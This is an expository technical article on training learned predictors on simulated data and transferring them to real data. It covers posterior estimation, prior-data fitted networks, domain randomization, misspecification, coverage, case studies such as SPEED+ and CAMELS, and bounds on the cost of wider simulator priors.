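# Sim-to-real transfer with learned predictors: diversity of simulated training data and predictive uncertainty

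## How a predictor is trained on simulated data

Sim-to-real transfer means training a model on the output of a computer simulation and then using it on data from the real world. Simulations supply many examples with the right answer attached, which are often scarce in real data. Astronomers use this method to estimate the masses of colliding stars from a detector's signal, and roboticists use it to find objects in a camera image. A *learned predictor* is a model, usually a neural network, that learns only from simulated pairs of data and answer and then runs on new data without retraining.

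A *simulator* is a program that takes some quantities, its *parameters*, and produces synthetic data, usually with random noise. Building a training set with a simulator requires deciding how widely to vary those parameters. Real data differ somewhat from simulated data, so a wider range makes it more likely that the training set includes examples close to the real data. A wider range can also make the predictor's answers less certain, because more possibilities have to be considered.

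### From simulator to prediction

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for working scientists, uses the example of a thrown ball. The simulator takes the angle of the throw and returns the distance the ball travels. The force is always the same, but a random tailwind and measurement error make the distance vary between throws at the same angle. The task is to infer the angle from a measured distance.

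The modeller first chooses a *simulator prior*, the distribution that the training angles are drawn from, which in this example is a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. Its centre, spread and two cut-offs are the *simulator hyperparameters*, which stay fixed from then on. The program draws 1,000 angles from the prior and runs the simulator once for each, producing 1,000 pairs of angle and distance. The modeller then trains a neural network on these pairs to take a distance as input and output a probability distribution over angles. When the network is given a real measurement of 13 metres, its output has two humps, because a low throw and a high throw both travel that far while a throw in between goes further. The same network can be used for 15 or 16 metres without new simulations.

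Scientific uses follow the same steps with more parameters. *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) describes predictors that infer four properties of the universe from simulated observations of its large-scale structure. The simulator prior is uniform over a box, in which the density of matter ranges from 0.27 to 0.37, the parameter for the expansion rate ranges from 0.63 to 0.71, and two other quantities have their own ranges. The simulator hyperparameters are the eight endpoints of these four ranges. Each network trains on 3,000 simulations.

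Uniform ranges like these are common. Deistler and colleagues point out that people like them because they are easy to construct and look neutral, but that they commit the modeller to a scale. For example, a friction coefficient spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 is far from even on a logarithmic scale.

### What the training loss does

Write $\theta$ for the simulator parameters, $x$ for the data and $q(\theta \mid x)$ for the distribution that the network outputs. The usual training objective is the log loss, which is large whenever the network gave low probability to the parameters that actually produced the data:

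$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)}\left[-\log q(\theta \mid x)\right]$$

The average runs over simulated pairs, and these follow the joint distribution $p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)$: first the prior, then the simulator. The same joint distribution equals $p(x)\,p(\theta \mid x)$, where $p(\theta \mid x)$ is the *posterior*, the distribution over the parameters after updating the prior on the data. Substituting this gives

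$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the posterior, a measure of its spread, and does not depend on the network. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the posterior and the network's output. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so the only way to lower the loss is to bring the output closer to the posterior. Training only requires running the simulator, not calculating the posterior or even the probability of the data given the parameters, which is infeasible to calculate for many simulators.

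Some predictors output a single number and train on squared error instead. A similar split applies. With $m(x)$ for the posterior mean,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta - f(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\theta - m(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|m(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

and since the first term on the right does not involve the network $f$, the best $f$ is the posterior mean. Jeffrey and Wandelt (2020), in *Solving high-dimensional parameter inference*, add a second network that trains on the squared errors of the first and so learns the posterior variance. For many purposes a mean and a variance are all anyone wants. They can mislead, though. In the ball example the posterior mean for 13 metres falls between the two humps, at an angle that would send the ball too far.

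Both results assume a perfect optimum, unlimited simulations and a sufficiently flexible network. To see how close real networks get, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compared trained networks with a slow but accurate sampling method on classification problems where that method was feasible. The gap between them was small, and widest for kinds of data that had been rare in training.

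The target is the posterior under the simulator prior. By Bayes' theorem, this posterior is proportional to $p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution the modeller sampled from, so the trained predictor carries that distribution as a built-in assumption about the world. Suppose an instrument reports a quantity plus noise of variance 1. If the training values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the ideal squared-error network halves every reading. If the prior variance is 9, it multiplies every reading by 0.9. A reading of 2 therefore yields an estimate of 1 from one network and 1.8 from the other, though the simulator, the noise and the architecture are identical. A uniform prior excludes every value outside its range. With the cosmological box above, the exact posterior assigns zero probability to a matter density of 0.40, however strongly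 the data favour it.

### Predicting parameters and predicting new data

The ball-throwing network is an example of *neural posterior estimation* (NPE), in which the network outputs a posterior over the simulator parameters themselves. NPE is useful in gravitational-wave astronomy because it is fast. When two neutron stars merge, astronomers need to know quickly where to point their telescopes; after the merger detected in 2017, they took 11 hours to find the matching flash of light. In *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated merger signals with simulated detector noise added. It infers all 17 parameters of a merger in about one second, where the best earlier method took two hours. Its 90% probability region of the sky is typically 30% smaller than that of the fast approximate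 method used for initial alerts. Physicists in this field can calculate the probability of the data for given parameters, so Dax and colleagues also reweight the network's output to correct its errors, a check that many other users of NPE don't have.

*Prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs) answer a different kind of question. Given a table of examples, what is the missing value in a new row? Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced them. Here one simulated case is an entire dataset. The program draws a mechanism $t$ from the prior, generates a dataset with it and hides some of the answers. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, takes the visible rows as input and outputs a distribution for each hidden answer. The loss is again the log loss, and the argument above carries over, except that the optimum is now the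 posterior predictive distribution

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt$$

where $D$ is the visible dataset, $x$ the new row and $y$ its missing value. In words, this is an average of the predictions of all the mechanisms in the prior, each weighted by its probability given the dataset. The network goes straight to the average and never writes down a posterior over mechanisms, which is the main difference from NPE.

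*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) presents TabPFN, the best-known PFN. To generate each synthetic table, a program first draws overall properties, such as the number of rows and columns, and then a random graph of causes and effects. It passes random noise through the graph, transforms it with small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, and uses the values at some of the graph's nodes as columns. Training used around 100 million such tables. Hollmann and colleagues call the overall properties "hyperparameters", but the program redraws them for every table, so they correspond to simulator parameters. The simulator hyperparameters are the fixed ranges and weights that control those draws.

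TabPFN can predict properties of explosives, although its simulator was not designed with them in mind. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,533 laboratory measurements, from 516 compounds, of how hard a blow sets off an explosive. Without retraining or tuning, it beat the best published models on this property and the two others they tried, and it returned a full distribution for each compound. The method is also no longer limited to small tables, since *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports leading results on tables with up to a million training rows, with a model still trained only on synthetic data.

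### Domain randomization

In robotics the simulator is often a physics engine with a renderer that draws the scene. *Domain randomization* means training on simulations with deliberately varied settings, so that reality looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train detectors that locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They rendered each training image with random colours or patterns on its surfaces, random lights, up to ten irrelevant objects and a slightly displaced camera, without trying to make it realistic. On real photographs the detectors had an average error of about 1.5 cm.

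The technique took its present form in robot vision and control in the late 2010s. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, traces it to work in the 1990s that added random noise to simulated sensors and motors.

This tradition developed separately from Bayesian statistics, but it uses the training procedure described above. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes it as an ordinary supervised loss averaged over both relevant properties, such as an object's position, and properties that should be irrelevant, such as its texture. Tobin and colleagues trained on squared error, so their detector approximates the average position of the object given the image, under the randomized renderer. They also mention a failure consistent with this. With a poorly chosen learning rate, training could get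 stuck with the network placing every object at the centre of the table, which is roughly the mean of the simulator prior and therefore the best prediction for a network that ignores the image.

### Width, number of cases and number of mechanisms

Papers in all these fields recommend "diverse" training data, but "diverse" does not always mean the same thing. One meaning is the *width* of the simulator prior, or how far it spreads. For example, changing the range for matter density from 0.27–0.37 to 0.1–0.5 increases only the width.

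The number of distinct cases that the program draws also matters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of different regression problems in training while holding the total amount of training data fixed. With up to about 64 problems, the transformer behaved like an ideal Bayesian whose prior contained exactly those problems, and it could solve new ones only when trained on many more. A predictor can therefore learn just the cases it was trained on, even if they were drawn from a wide prior. Similarly, with 10,000 training images, Tobin and colleagues' robot detector became much less accurate when the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

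A third option is to add new kinds of mechanism. A simulator of thrown balls that covers every angle still uses a single law of motion, and adding air resistance would introduce a new mechanism. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a PFN-style model, is trained on synthetic tables that mix 12 classes of random function. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) compares different mixtures while keeping the network architecture and the number of synthetic datasets (40,000) constant, the kind of control needed to attribute a result to the mechanisms.

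These quantities can interact. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) mapped one measure of task diversity against the number of training tasks. They found that as this measure increased, transformers went from learning solutions that worked only within the training distribution to learning ones that also worked outside it. A claim that "more diversity helped" is hard to use without knowing which quantity changed. For example, widening a prior without adding simulations spreads the simulations more thinly. Doubling all four cosmological ranges multiplies the volume of the box by 16.

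### Uncertainty, accuracy and coverage

*Predictive uncertainty* is the spread of the distribution or interval that a predictor gives for its answer. Part of it is irreducible noise. Even someone who knew the exact angle of the next throw could not say exactly where the ball would land, because of the wind. The rest comes from limited knowledge, in this case not knowing the angle, and more data can shrink it. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, separate the two with an identity from information theory:

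$$H(y \mid D) = \mathbb{E}_{t \mid D}\left[H(y \mid t)\right] + I(t; y \mid D)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about an outcome $y$ given data $D$. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that would remain if the mechanism $t$ were known. The second is the information the outcome would give about the mechanism, and it is large when the mechanisms that remain plausible given $D$ predict different outcomes. In NPE the answer is a fixed unknown parameter, so its spread reflects limited knowledge, even when noise in the data causes it. For example, timing the ball's flight would distinguish the low throw from the high one.

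Accuracy measures how close the predictor's best guess is to the truth. Judging its stated uncertainty requires two other measures, coverage and interval length. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value, so 90% intervals should contain it 90% of the time. *Interval length* matters too, because an interval from 0 to 90 degrees contains the angle of every forward throw but is useless. Among intervals with the right coverage, shorter ones are more informative. The object detector above outputs coordinates without intervals, so we can measure its accuracy but not its coverage.

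Coverage is also an average, so it can hide poor coverage in some cases. A predictor that covers every easy case and 80% of the hard ones reaches 90% if the two are equally common. An exact posterior has correct coverage in just this averaged sense. If the parameters come from the simulator prior and the data from the simulator, its 90% interval contains the parameter with probability 0.9 for any given data, and therefore in 90% of all simulated cases. For the earlier instrument, with noise of variance 1 and a prior of variance 1, the ideal 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time over the whole prior, but only about a quarter of the time when the true value is 3, far out in the tail of the prior.

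## Why a predictor trained in simulation fails on real data

Correct average coverage requires real data to come exactly from the simulator and its prior, but they rarely do. Machine-learning researchers call the difference between a predictor's training data and the data it is used on *distribution shift*. *Misspecification* means that no setting of the simulator, or none that its prior makes likely, reproduces the real data.

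### Three kinds of mismatch

In the mildest case, the simulator's prior includes the real parameter but gives it a low probability. This happens with the earlier instrument when the true value is 3. The simulator models the instrument exactly, but the prior pulls the estimate towards 0, and the interval usually misses the true value. More readings help because enough data will outweigh a low prior probability. Widening the prior by raising its variance from 1 to 9 also helps, bringing the coverage at 3 back to about 90%.

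The real parameter can also lie outside the simulated range. Deistler and colleagues give the example of someone who throws the ball backwards, at a negative angle that the simulator prior excludes. The simulator could model this throw, but it was never run at that angle. As with a matter density outside the cosmological box, no amount of data can recover the true angle unless the range is extended to negative angles.

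Finally, the simulator may lack a mechanism that operates in the real system, so no parameter setting can reproduce its effect. In another example from the same tutorial, a strong gust carries the ball further than any simulated throw. Widening the range of angles doesn't help, because the prior already includes every forward angle.

Whether a mismatch counts as a narrow range or a missing mechanism depends on what the modeller can adjust. If the program draws the wind from a distribution, the modeller can widen that distribution to include gusts. If the program has no wind, someone has to add it.

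Real data can look ordinary even when the simulator is missing a mechanism. Suppose the real thrower is weaker than the simulator assumes. Most of the throws still land at distances that occur in the simulation, but at different angles. The network would then infer an angle much closer to 0 or 90 degrees for a short throw made at 45. A wider prior over angles can't fix this, and may worsen it by letting the inferred angle shift further to account for the error.

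*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between simulator and reality a *simulation gap*. Under the usual statistical definition, a model is misspecified only when no parameter setting reproduces the real data. The paper also counts a model as misspecified when its prior is badly placed, because the prior determines which data the network trains on.

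One of their experiments combines a prior that is too narrow with a missing mechanism. The simulator is a program that draws handwritten digits, and the network infers 20 quantities describing the style of the handwriting. They trained it on the digits 0 to 4 with half the normal spread of styles. Its typical error was 0.11 on similar images, 0.42 on the same digits in more extreme styles, and 0.75 to 0.99 on the digits 5 to 9. Training on the full spread of styles would address the error on extreme styles but not the error on new digits, since no style turns a 3 into a 7. In a variant where the network also received the digit's label, however, extreme styles harmed performance about as much as new digits did.

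### Two errors that add up

When a predictor fails on real data, part of the error would remain even if the network had learned its task perfectly. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $f(x)$ the network's estimate and $m(x)$ the mean of the exact posterior under the simulator. Then

$$f(x) - \theta = \big(m(x) - \theta\big) + \big(f(x) - m(x)\big)$$

The first bracket is the error of the exact posterior, and the second is the network's deviation from that posterior. On simulated data, the first averages to zero and training shrinks the second. On real data, the first may not average to zero and the second may stay large, and the two can add up or partly cancel.

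To isolate the first error, suppose the real instrument reads 3 units too high and the simulator doesn't include this fault. The true value is 0 and the reading is 3. With the prior of variance 1, the exact posterior has mean 1.5 and a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 2.7, which excludes the true value. More readings make the error worse. After 100 readings that average 3, the interval runs from about 2.8 to 3.1. Even a perfect network would reproduce this narrow posterior around the wrong value.

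The second error arises because the training loss averages only over simulated data. Where the simulator produces no data, the network's output does not affect the loss, so training does not push it towards the exact posterior. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network can behave erratically on unfamiliar data, and that it often fails to return either a very wide posterior or the posterior for the most similar simulated data.

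Schmitt and colleagues measured this second error by comparing NPE with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC takes many random steps through the possible parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is slow because it starts again for every dataset, and it requires calculating the probability of the data. But it has no training set to extrapolate from.

The test case was a model of quick decisions between two options, in which evidence builds up as a noisy random walk until it reaches a threshold. The task is to infer five parameters from a person's reaction times. The simulator assumes that people pay attention throughout. Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the reaction times with very fast guesses, very slow responses like those mind-wandering causes, or a mixture of both. They gave 100 datasets of each kind to both methods and measured the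 distance between the two methods' posteriors.

| Test data | Median distance between NPE and MCMC posteriors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.13–0.56 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 0.23–1.01 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 0.83–3.18 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 1.44–3.40 |

Both methods assumed the same wrong model, so the growing distance comes from the network. For the same reason, these figures leave out the first error. A model without inattention can fit the fast guesses only by adjusting its five parameters, and MCMC will estimate those parameters very precisely even though the model is wrong.

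### Checking for data unlike anything simulated

A user with real data usually has neither the true parameters nor an MCMC reference. Schmitt and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the data resemble the simulations before trusting the posterior. Many NPE systems contain a summary network, which compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. After training, the user passes the real data through the same network and compares the result with the simulated summaries using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two samples. Repeating the comparison with simulated data in place of real data shows how large a distance arises by chance. A common choice is to flag the real data when their distance exceeds 95% of the distances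 from simulated data.

In the reaction-time experiment, this distance rose from 0.45 on clean data to 2.68 with fast guesses, in the same order as the gap between NPE and MCMC. The check needs no real data during training and no knowledge of the true parameters.

However, the check can only detect differences that remain after the data is compressed. In a simpler experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to estimate the two coordinates of a mean from 100 noisy points, a task for which two summary numbers are enough. With two, the check detected a wrong prior but not a wrong noise level. With four, it detected both, but the network's estimates also became more sensitive to the wrong noise level.

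Missing such a fault can matter even when the estimate hardly changes. If the real noise has four times the assumed variance, the average of 100 points still looks ordinary, but the exact posterior is too narrow. A quick calculation shows that its 90% intervals would contain the truth only about 59% of the time.

The check can also miss errors when there is little real data. Schmitt and colleagues applied it to a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany, and the real case numbers passed. To judge how much this result meant, they simulated epidemics from three altered models, each missing one component. With a single time series per test, the check detected the alterations 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time. With five series, it detected practically all of them. Only one real series was available for Germany, so the pass is moderate evidence for the model.

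Detecting a problem doesn't correct the posterior, and *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent method that does so by changing the trained network's input and leaving the network as it is. The method searches for the summary whose typical data best match the observations, using a distance that a few outliers can't dominate, and gives that summary to the network. This suits a dataset with some corrupted points, but it is less clear that it would help when every point comes from a mechanism that differs from the simulator's.

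### Spacecraft images: SPEED+

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) tests a simple predictor on real photographs from the SPEED+ benchmark. The task is to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from one camera image. Almost no labelled photographs from orbit exist, so training relies on rendered images. The benchmark pairs these with photographs of a physical mock-up: 6,740 under diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from Earth, and 2,791 under a lamp that imitates harsh direct sunlight.

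The spacecraft's distances and orientations follow matching distributions in the rendered and real images, so the difference lies in appearance. The renderer uses a quick formula for light on foil and metal that does not reproduce the bright reflections, hard shadows and saturated pixels of real images. Rendering the spacecraft in a wider range of positions would not add these effects, because the formula cannot produce them.

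Dolgov trained four versions of the predictor on 28,000 rendered images, all starting from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. Two versions keep ResNet-50 frozen and train only a small added network, while the other two also train ResNet-50's last stage. One version of each pair uses *augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images' brightness and contrast, adds soft glare, blur and noise, and erases small patches. Dolgov ran each version with three random seeds and used no real images for training or choosing the model.

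The table gives average rotation errors in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). Random guessing would give an average error of 2.21. The last two columns show how often the true orientation fell inside regions calibrated to contain it 90% of the time on synthetic images.

| Version | Error, synthetic | Error, diffuse light | Error, harsh light | Coverage, diffuse light | Coverage, harsh light |
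|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.04 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Frozen, augmented | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Last stage trained | 0.32 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Last stage trained, augmented | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.47 | 33–38% | 13–15% |

The regions come from split conformal prediction. Dolgov ran each predictor on 1,000 fresh synthetic images and found the angle that 90% of its errors stayed within. A cone of that angle around any new estimate should then contain the true orientation 90% of the time, if the new images come from the same distribution. On further synthetic images, the cones contained the true orientation 89–91% of the time. On real images, the cones from the two versions with a trained last stage contained it only 21–38% of the time under diffuse light and 9–15% under harsh light.

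The frozen versions have better coverage only because each of their cones contains 42–56% of all possible orientations, which is too wide to navigate by. Training the last stage shrank the cone from more than 2 radians to about 0.5, because errors on synthetic images fell sharply. Errors on real images also fell, but much less, so coverage collapsed. To reach 90% coverage under harsh light, the unaugmented version would need a cone of about 2.8 radians, which contains 78% of all orientations.

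These cones are the same size for every image, so they could not have widened for an unfamiliar one. The study therefore shows that calibration on synthetic data doesn't transfer, but leaves open how a network that outputs its own distribution would behave on the same photographs.

#### Which improvements carried over

Dolgov also measured how much of each improvement on synthetic images carried over to real ones. An early frozen version used 4,000 training images and less informative image features. Moving to 28,000 images and more informative features cut the synthetic error from 1.65 to 1.03. On real images under diffuse light, about a third of this gain carried over. Under harsh light, the error fell only from 2.04 to 1.99, which is within the variation between seeds. Further tuning cut the error on synthetic images by another 0.10 but did not improve it on real ones.

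More examples from the same renderer mostly helped on images from that renderer. Training the last stage was much more useful. It cut the synthetic error from 1.03 to 0.32, and 83% of that gain carried over to real data under diffuse light and 63% under harsh light. A lower error in simulation is therefore weak evidence of a lower error in reality unless one knows what produced it.

Augmentation varies the training images in the ways the modeller expects reality to differ from simulation. Dolgov designed the augmentations to prepare the network for harsh light, but they mostly imitate smooth, gentle changes in illumination. They helped mainly with changes of that kind. With the last stage trained, they reduced the error under diffuse light by 0.17 to 0.19 on every seed. They had no clear effect under harsh light, where the error changed by +0.12, −0.27 and −0.05 on the three seeds.

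With the frozen network, the order was reversed. Augmentation helped more under harsh light on every seed, but it increased errors on synthetic data. The explanation is also unsettled. Dolgov suspected that the blur, noise and soft glare were working against the sharp features of harsh light, but removing them did not clearly improve the results. Repeating one run on different hardware changed its harsh-light error by 0.14, as much as the effects in question.

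Dolgov also tried adjusting the trained network to unlabelled real images by recomputing the averages and variances it uses to normalise its internal signals. This lowered the average error by 0.09 under diffuse light and 0.16 under harsh light. But coverage reached only 24–40% and 11–20% in those conditions, respectively, because the cones were still sized from errors on synthetic images.

This predictor was deliberately basic and worked on small images, and the leading method for SPEED+ closes far more of the gap. But stronger systems have also performed worse on real images. In a 2019 competition on the benchmark's predecessor, the ten best entries scored 2.7 to 40 times worse on real images than on synthetic ones. The winner, which was chosen by its score on synthetic images, scored 40 times worse on real ones.

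### From one simulated universe to another

Cosmologists can test a predictor on a simulator that it wasn't trained on. CAMELS, a collection of more than 16,000 simulations, was created partly for such tests. Each simulation follows matter in a box about 120 million light years across. Star formation, exploding stars and black holes are too small to simulate directly, so each simulation code uses approximate recipes for them. The codes differ in these recipes and in how they calculate the motion of gas.

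CAMELS groups its simulations into *suites*, with one or more for each code. A standard suite has 1,000 simulations that vary six parameters. The density of matter ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and a measure of how clumpy matter is from 0.6 to 1.0. The other four parameters control how strongly black holes and exploding stars push gas around, and two of these four vary by a factor of 16. *The CAMELS project* (Ni, Genel and colleagues, 2023) describes later suites that vary as many as 28 parameters.

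An early result from CAMELS became a standard example of failed transfer. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022), Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues trained networks to infer the density of matter in the universe from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, such as its stellar mass and how fast it rotates. They trained separate networks on each of the two codes available at the time, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. The networks achieved a precision of about 10% on new galaxies from the code they were trained on, but gave wrong answers for most simulations from the other code.

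Both suites covered the same range of cosmological parameters, so unfamiliar matter densities didn't cause the failure. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues found that the two codes produce galaxies with quite different combinations of properties, even when the astrophysical parameters vary widely in both. Varying the parameters within one code's recipes didn't cover the galaxies produced by the other's, and the real universe presumably differs from both.

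Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up also called *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, added two more codes and found that no network worked across all four. A network trained on the Astrid code missed the true density by more than about 2.6 of its own standard deviations for fewer than 1% of Astrid galaxies, but for 11% of galaxies from IllustrisTNG, 26% from SIMBA and 30% from a code called Magneticum. The worst errors tended to involve galaxies at or beyond the edge of the training data, which fits the account of extrapolation above.

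Removing the galaxies with large errors naturally made the remaining predictions much better, but it required knowing the true density, which is unknown for real galaxies. To be usable on real data, the method would have to identify unusual galaxies from their properties alone. Echeverri and colleagues also trained networks on two codes together, but the networks still failed on a third. They suggest that such a network may first recognise which code a galaxy came from and then apply a rule specific to that code.

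Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) later reduced the problem in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* by training a network on maps of hydrogen gas from several simulation codes and penalising it for retaining information that identified the code. Compared with ordinary training, this improved performance on codes left out of training by about 17% for the density of matter and 38% for clumpiness.

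*Cosmology with one galaxy: An analytic formula* (Liao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) offers a physical explanation for the single-galaxy result. It presents a short formula that recovers the density of matter from a galaxy's properties in four simulation suites, and relates the formula to how well a galaxy's gravity holds on to its gas and heavy elements. The formula keeps the same form across simulation codes, but a few of its coefficients need readjusting for each one. That is easy in a simulation, where the true density is known, but for real galaxies it would require already knowing the density or having some other way to set the coefficients.

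Predictors lose the least accuracy on other simulation codes when they use many galaxies and rely less on the galaxies' internal properties. Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026), in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, trained networks on the positions and velocities of the galaxies in a simulated box. Velocities depend mainly on gravity, which the codes model similarly, and less on the uncertain recipes for galaxy formation. Networks that used the spatial relations between galaxies had an average error of about 10% on the training code and 10–17% on other codes. For simpler networks that used only velocities, the error rose from about 18% on the training code to 25% on other codes.

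These tests changed the simulation code but used exact velocities, whereas astronomers have to infer velocities from noisy measurements of distance and redshift. Baldwin and colleagues also did not test densities outside the CAMELS range, the irregular shape of real surveys, or most of the ways in which telescopes miss galaxies.

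## How a wider simulator prior protects against distribution shift

Widening a simulator prior to bring it closer to reality leaves less probability for each setting the narrower prior covered. A short result from information theory measures both the gain and the loss, and shows that an ideal predictor loses little by covering more settings.

### The price of not knowing which environment is real

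Call one complete setting of the simulator an *environment*. Each environment $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(x_{1:n})$ to every possible sequence of $n$ data points, and the simulator prior gives each environment a weight $w_\nu$, with the weights adding up to 1. Training on the log loss pushes a predictor of new data, such as a PFN, towards the weighted average of all its environments. The ideal predictor therefore gives a sequence the probability

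$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms: $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})$. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

$$-\log \xi(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\log \nu(x_{1:n}) + \log\frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

The left side is the predictor's total log loss over the sequence. The first term on the right is the total log loss of someone who knew from the start that $\nu$ was the real environment. Not knowing this adds at most $\log(1/w_\nu)$ to the total loss. The bound holds for every sequence, including unlucky ones. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same three-line derivation.

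With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and one extra bit means the predictor gives the actual data half as much probability. If the prior contains ten equally weighted environments, the extra loss in any of them is at most about 3.3 bits, and with a thousand it is at most 10 bits. These bounds apply to the total loss, so over 1,000 data points, 10 bits average 0.01 bits per point. If an environment has weight zero, $\log(1/w_\nu)$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

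The total extra loss is bounded because a posterior weight cannot exceed 1. By Bayes' theorem, the weight of environment $\nu$ after observing $x_{1:n}$ is $w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})$, so the extra loss is the logarithm of the factor by which that weight has grown. A weight that starts at one tenth can grow at most tenfold, which limits the extra loss to $\log 10$. The extra loss builds up only while the data are still identifying the environment.

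The same bound limits how far the predicted probabilities can be from the true ones. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the expected sum of squared differences between them, over all outcomes and time steps, is at most $\ln(1/w_\nu)$. For yes-or-no outcomes and ten equally weighted environments, the expected number of predictions off by more than 0.1 is at most about 115, however long the sequence runs.

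The case for a broader prior is that it raises the limit modestly in the environments already covered and makes it finite in the new ones. When a modeller goes from ten environments to a thousand, the limit rises from 3.3 bits to 10 in the original ten and falls from infinity to 10 bits in the 990 new ones.

Most simulators have continuous parameters, and then no single value has a positive weight. Hutter extends the bound to this case, using the prior's density $w(\theta)$ at the true parameters:

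$$\text{expected extra loss} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(\theta)} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\det \bar{J}_n + o(1)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $\bar{J}_n$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much information a typical data point carries about them. The second term grows slowly with $n$, because more data makes finer differences between parameter values detectable. Only the first term depends on the prior. Doubling all four ranges of the cosmological box divides the prior density by 16, which adds 4 bits to the total for data from inside the original box.

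### When no environment matches reality

Let $\mu$ be the real distribution of the data, which need not match any environment in the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu)$ is the average extra loss, over $n$ data points, from predicting with $\nu$ when the data come from $\mu$. Adding it to the earlier bound gives a limit for each environment, and since all of these limits hold at once, the lowest one counts:

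$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi) \;\le\; \min_{\nu}\left\{ D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu) + \log\frac{1}{w_\nu} \right\}$$

An environment can be useful here by being close to reality or by having a large weight, and the minimum is reached at the environment with the best trade-off between the two. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, call a closely related sum, divided by the number of data points, the "index of resolvability".

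If the data points are independent, the divergence is the same for each of them, so $D_n$ grows in proportion to $n$ while $\log(1/w_\nu)$ stays fixed. Suppose a crude environment has a weight of 1/2 and differs from reality by 0.1 bits per data point, while a detailed one has a weight of 1/1000 and differs by 0.01 bits. After 10 data points, the limit is 2 bits for the crude environment and about 10 for the detailed one. The limits are equal at around 100 data points, and after 1,000 they are 101 and 20 bits. A rare but realistic environment therefore helps a predictor little with ten data points per case but a lot with a thousand.

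No single environment needs a large weight, either. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, cite a version of the bound that pools all the environments within a divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ per data point from reality. If these environments have a combined weight of $W$, the extra loss is at most $\log(1/W) + n\varepsilon^2$. "Near something simulated" is the useful condition because a modeller can't make a simulator reproduce reality exactly, but can try to put a reasonable share of the prior on environments close to reality.

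The structural error term, $n\varepsilon^2$, grows with the amount of data. If the measuring instrument from the earlier example has a noise variance of 1 in simulation and 4 in reality, each reading adds about 1.2 bits of extra loss even when the true value is known, or 116 bits after 100 readings. Widening the prior over the measured quantity does not reduce this loss. Adding a second version of the simulator with a noise variance of 4, even at a weight of one in a thousand, limits the extra loss to 10 bits compared with a predictor that had the right noise level from the start. Without the second version, the extra loss exceeds 10 bits after nine readings.

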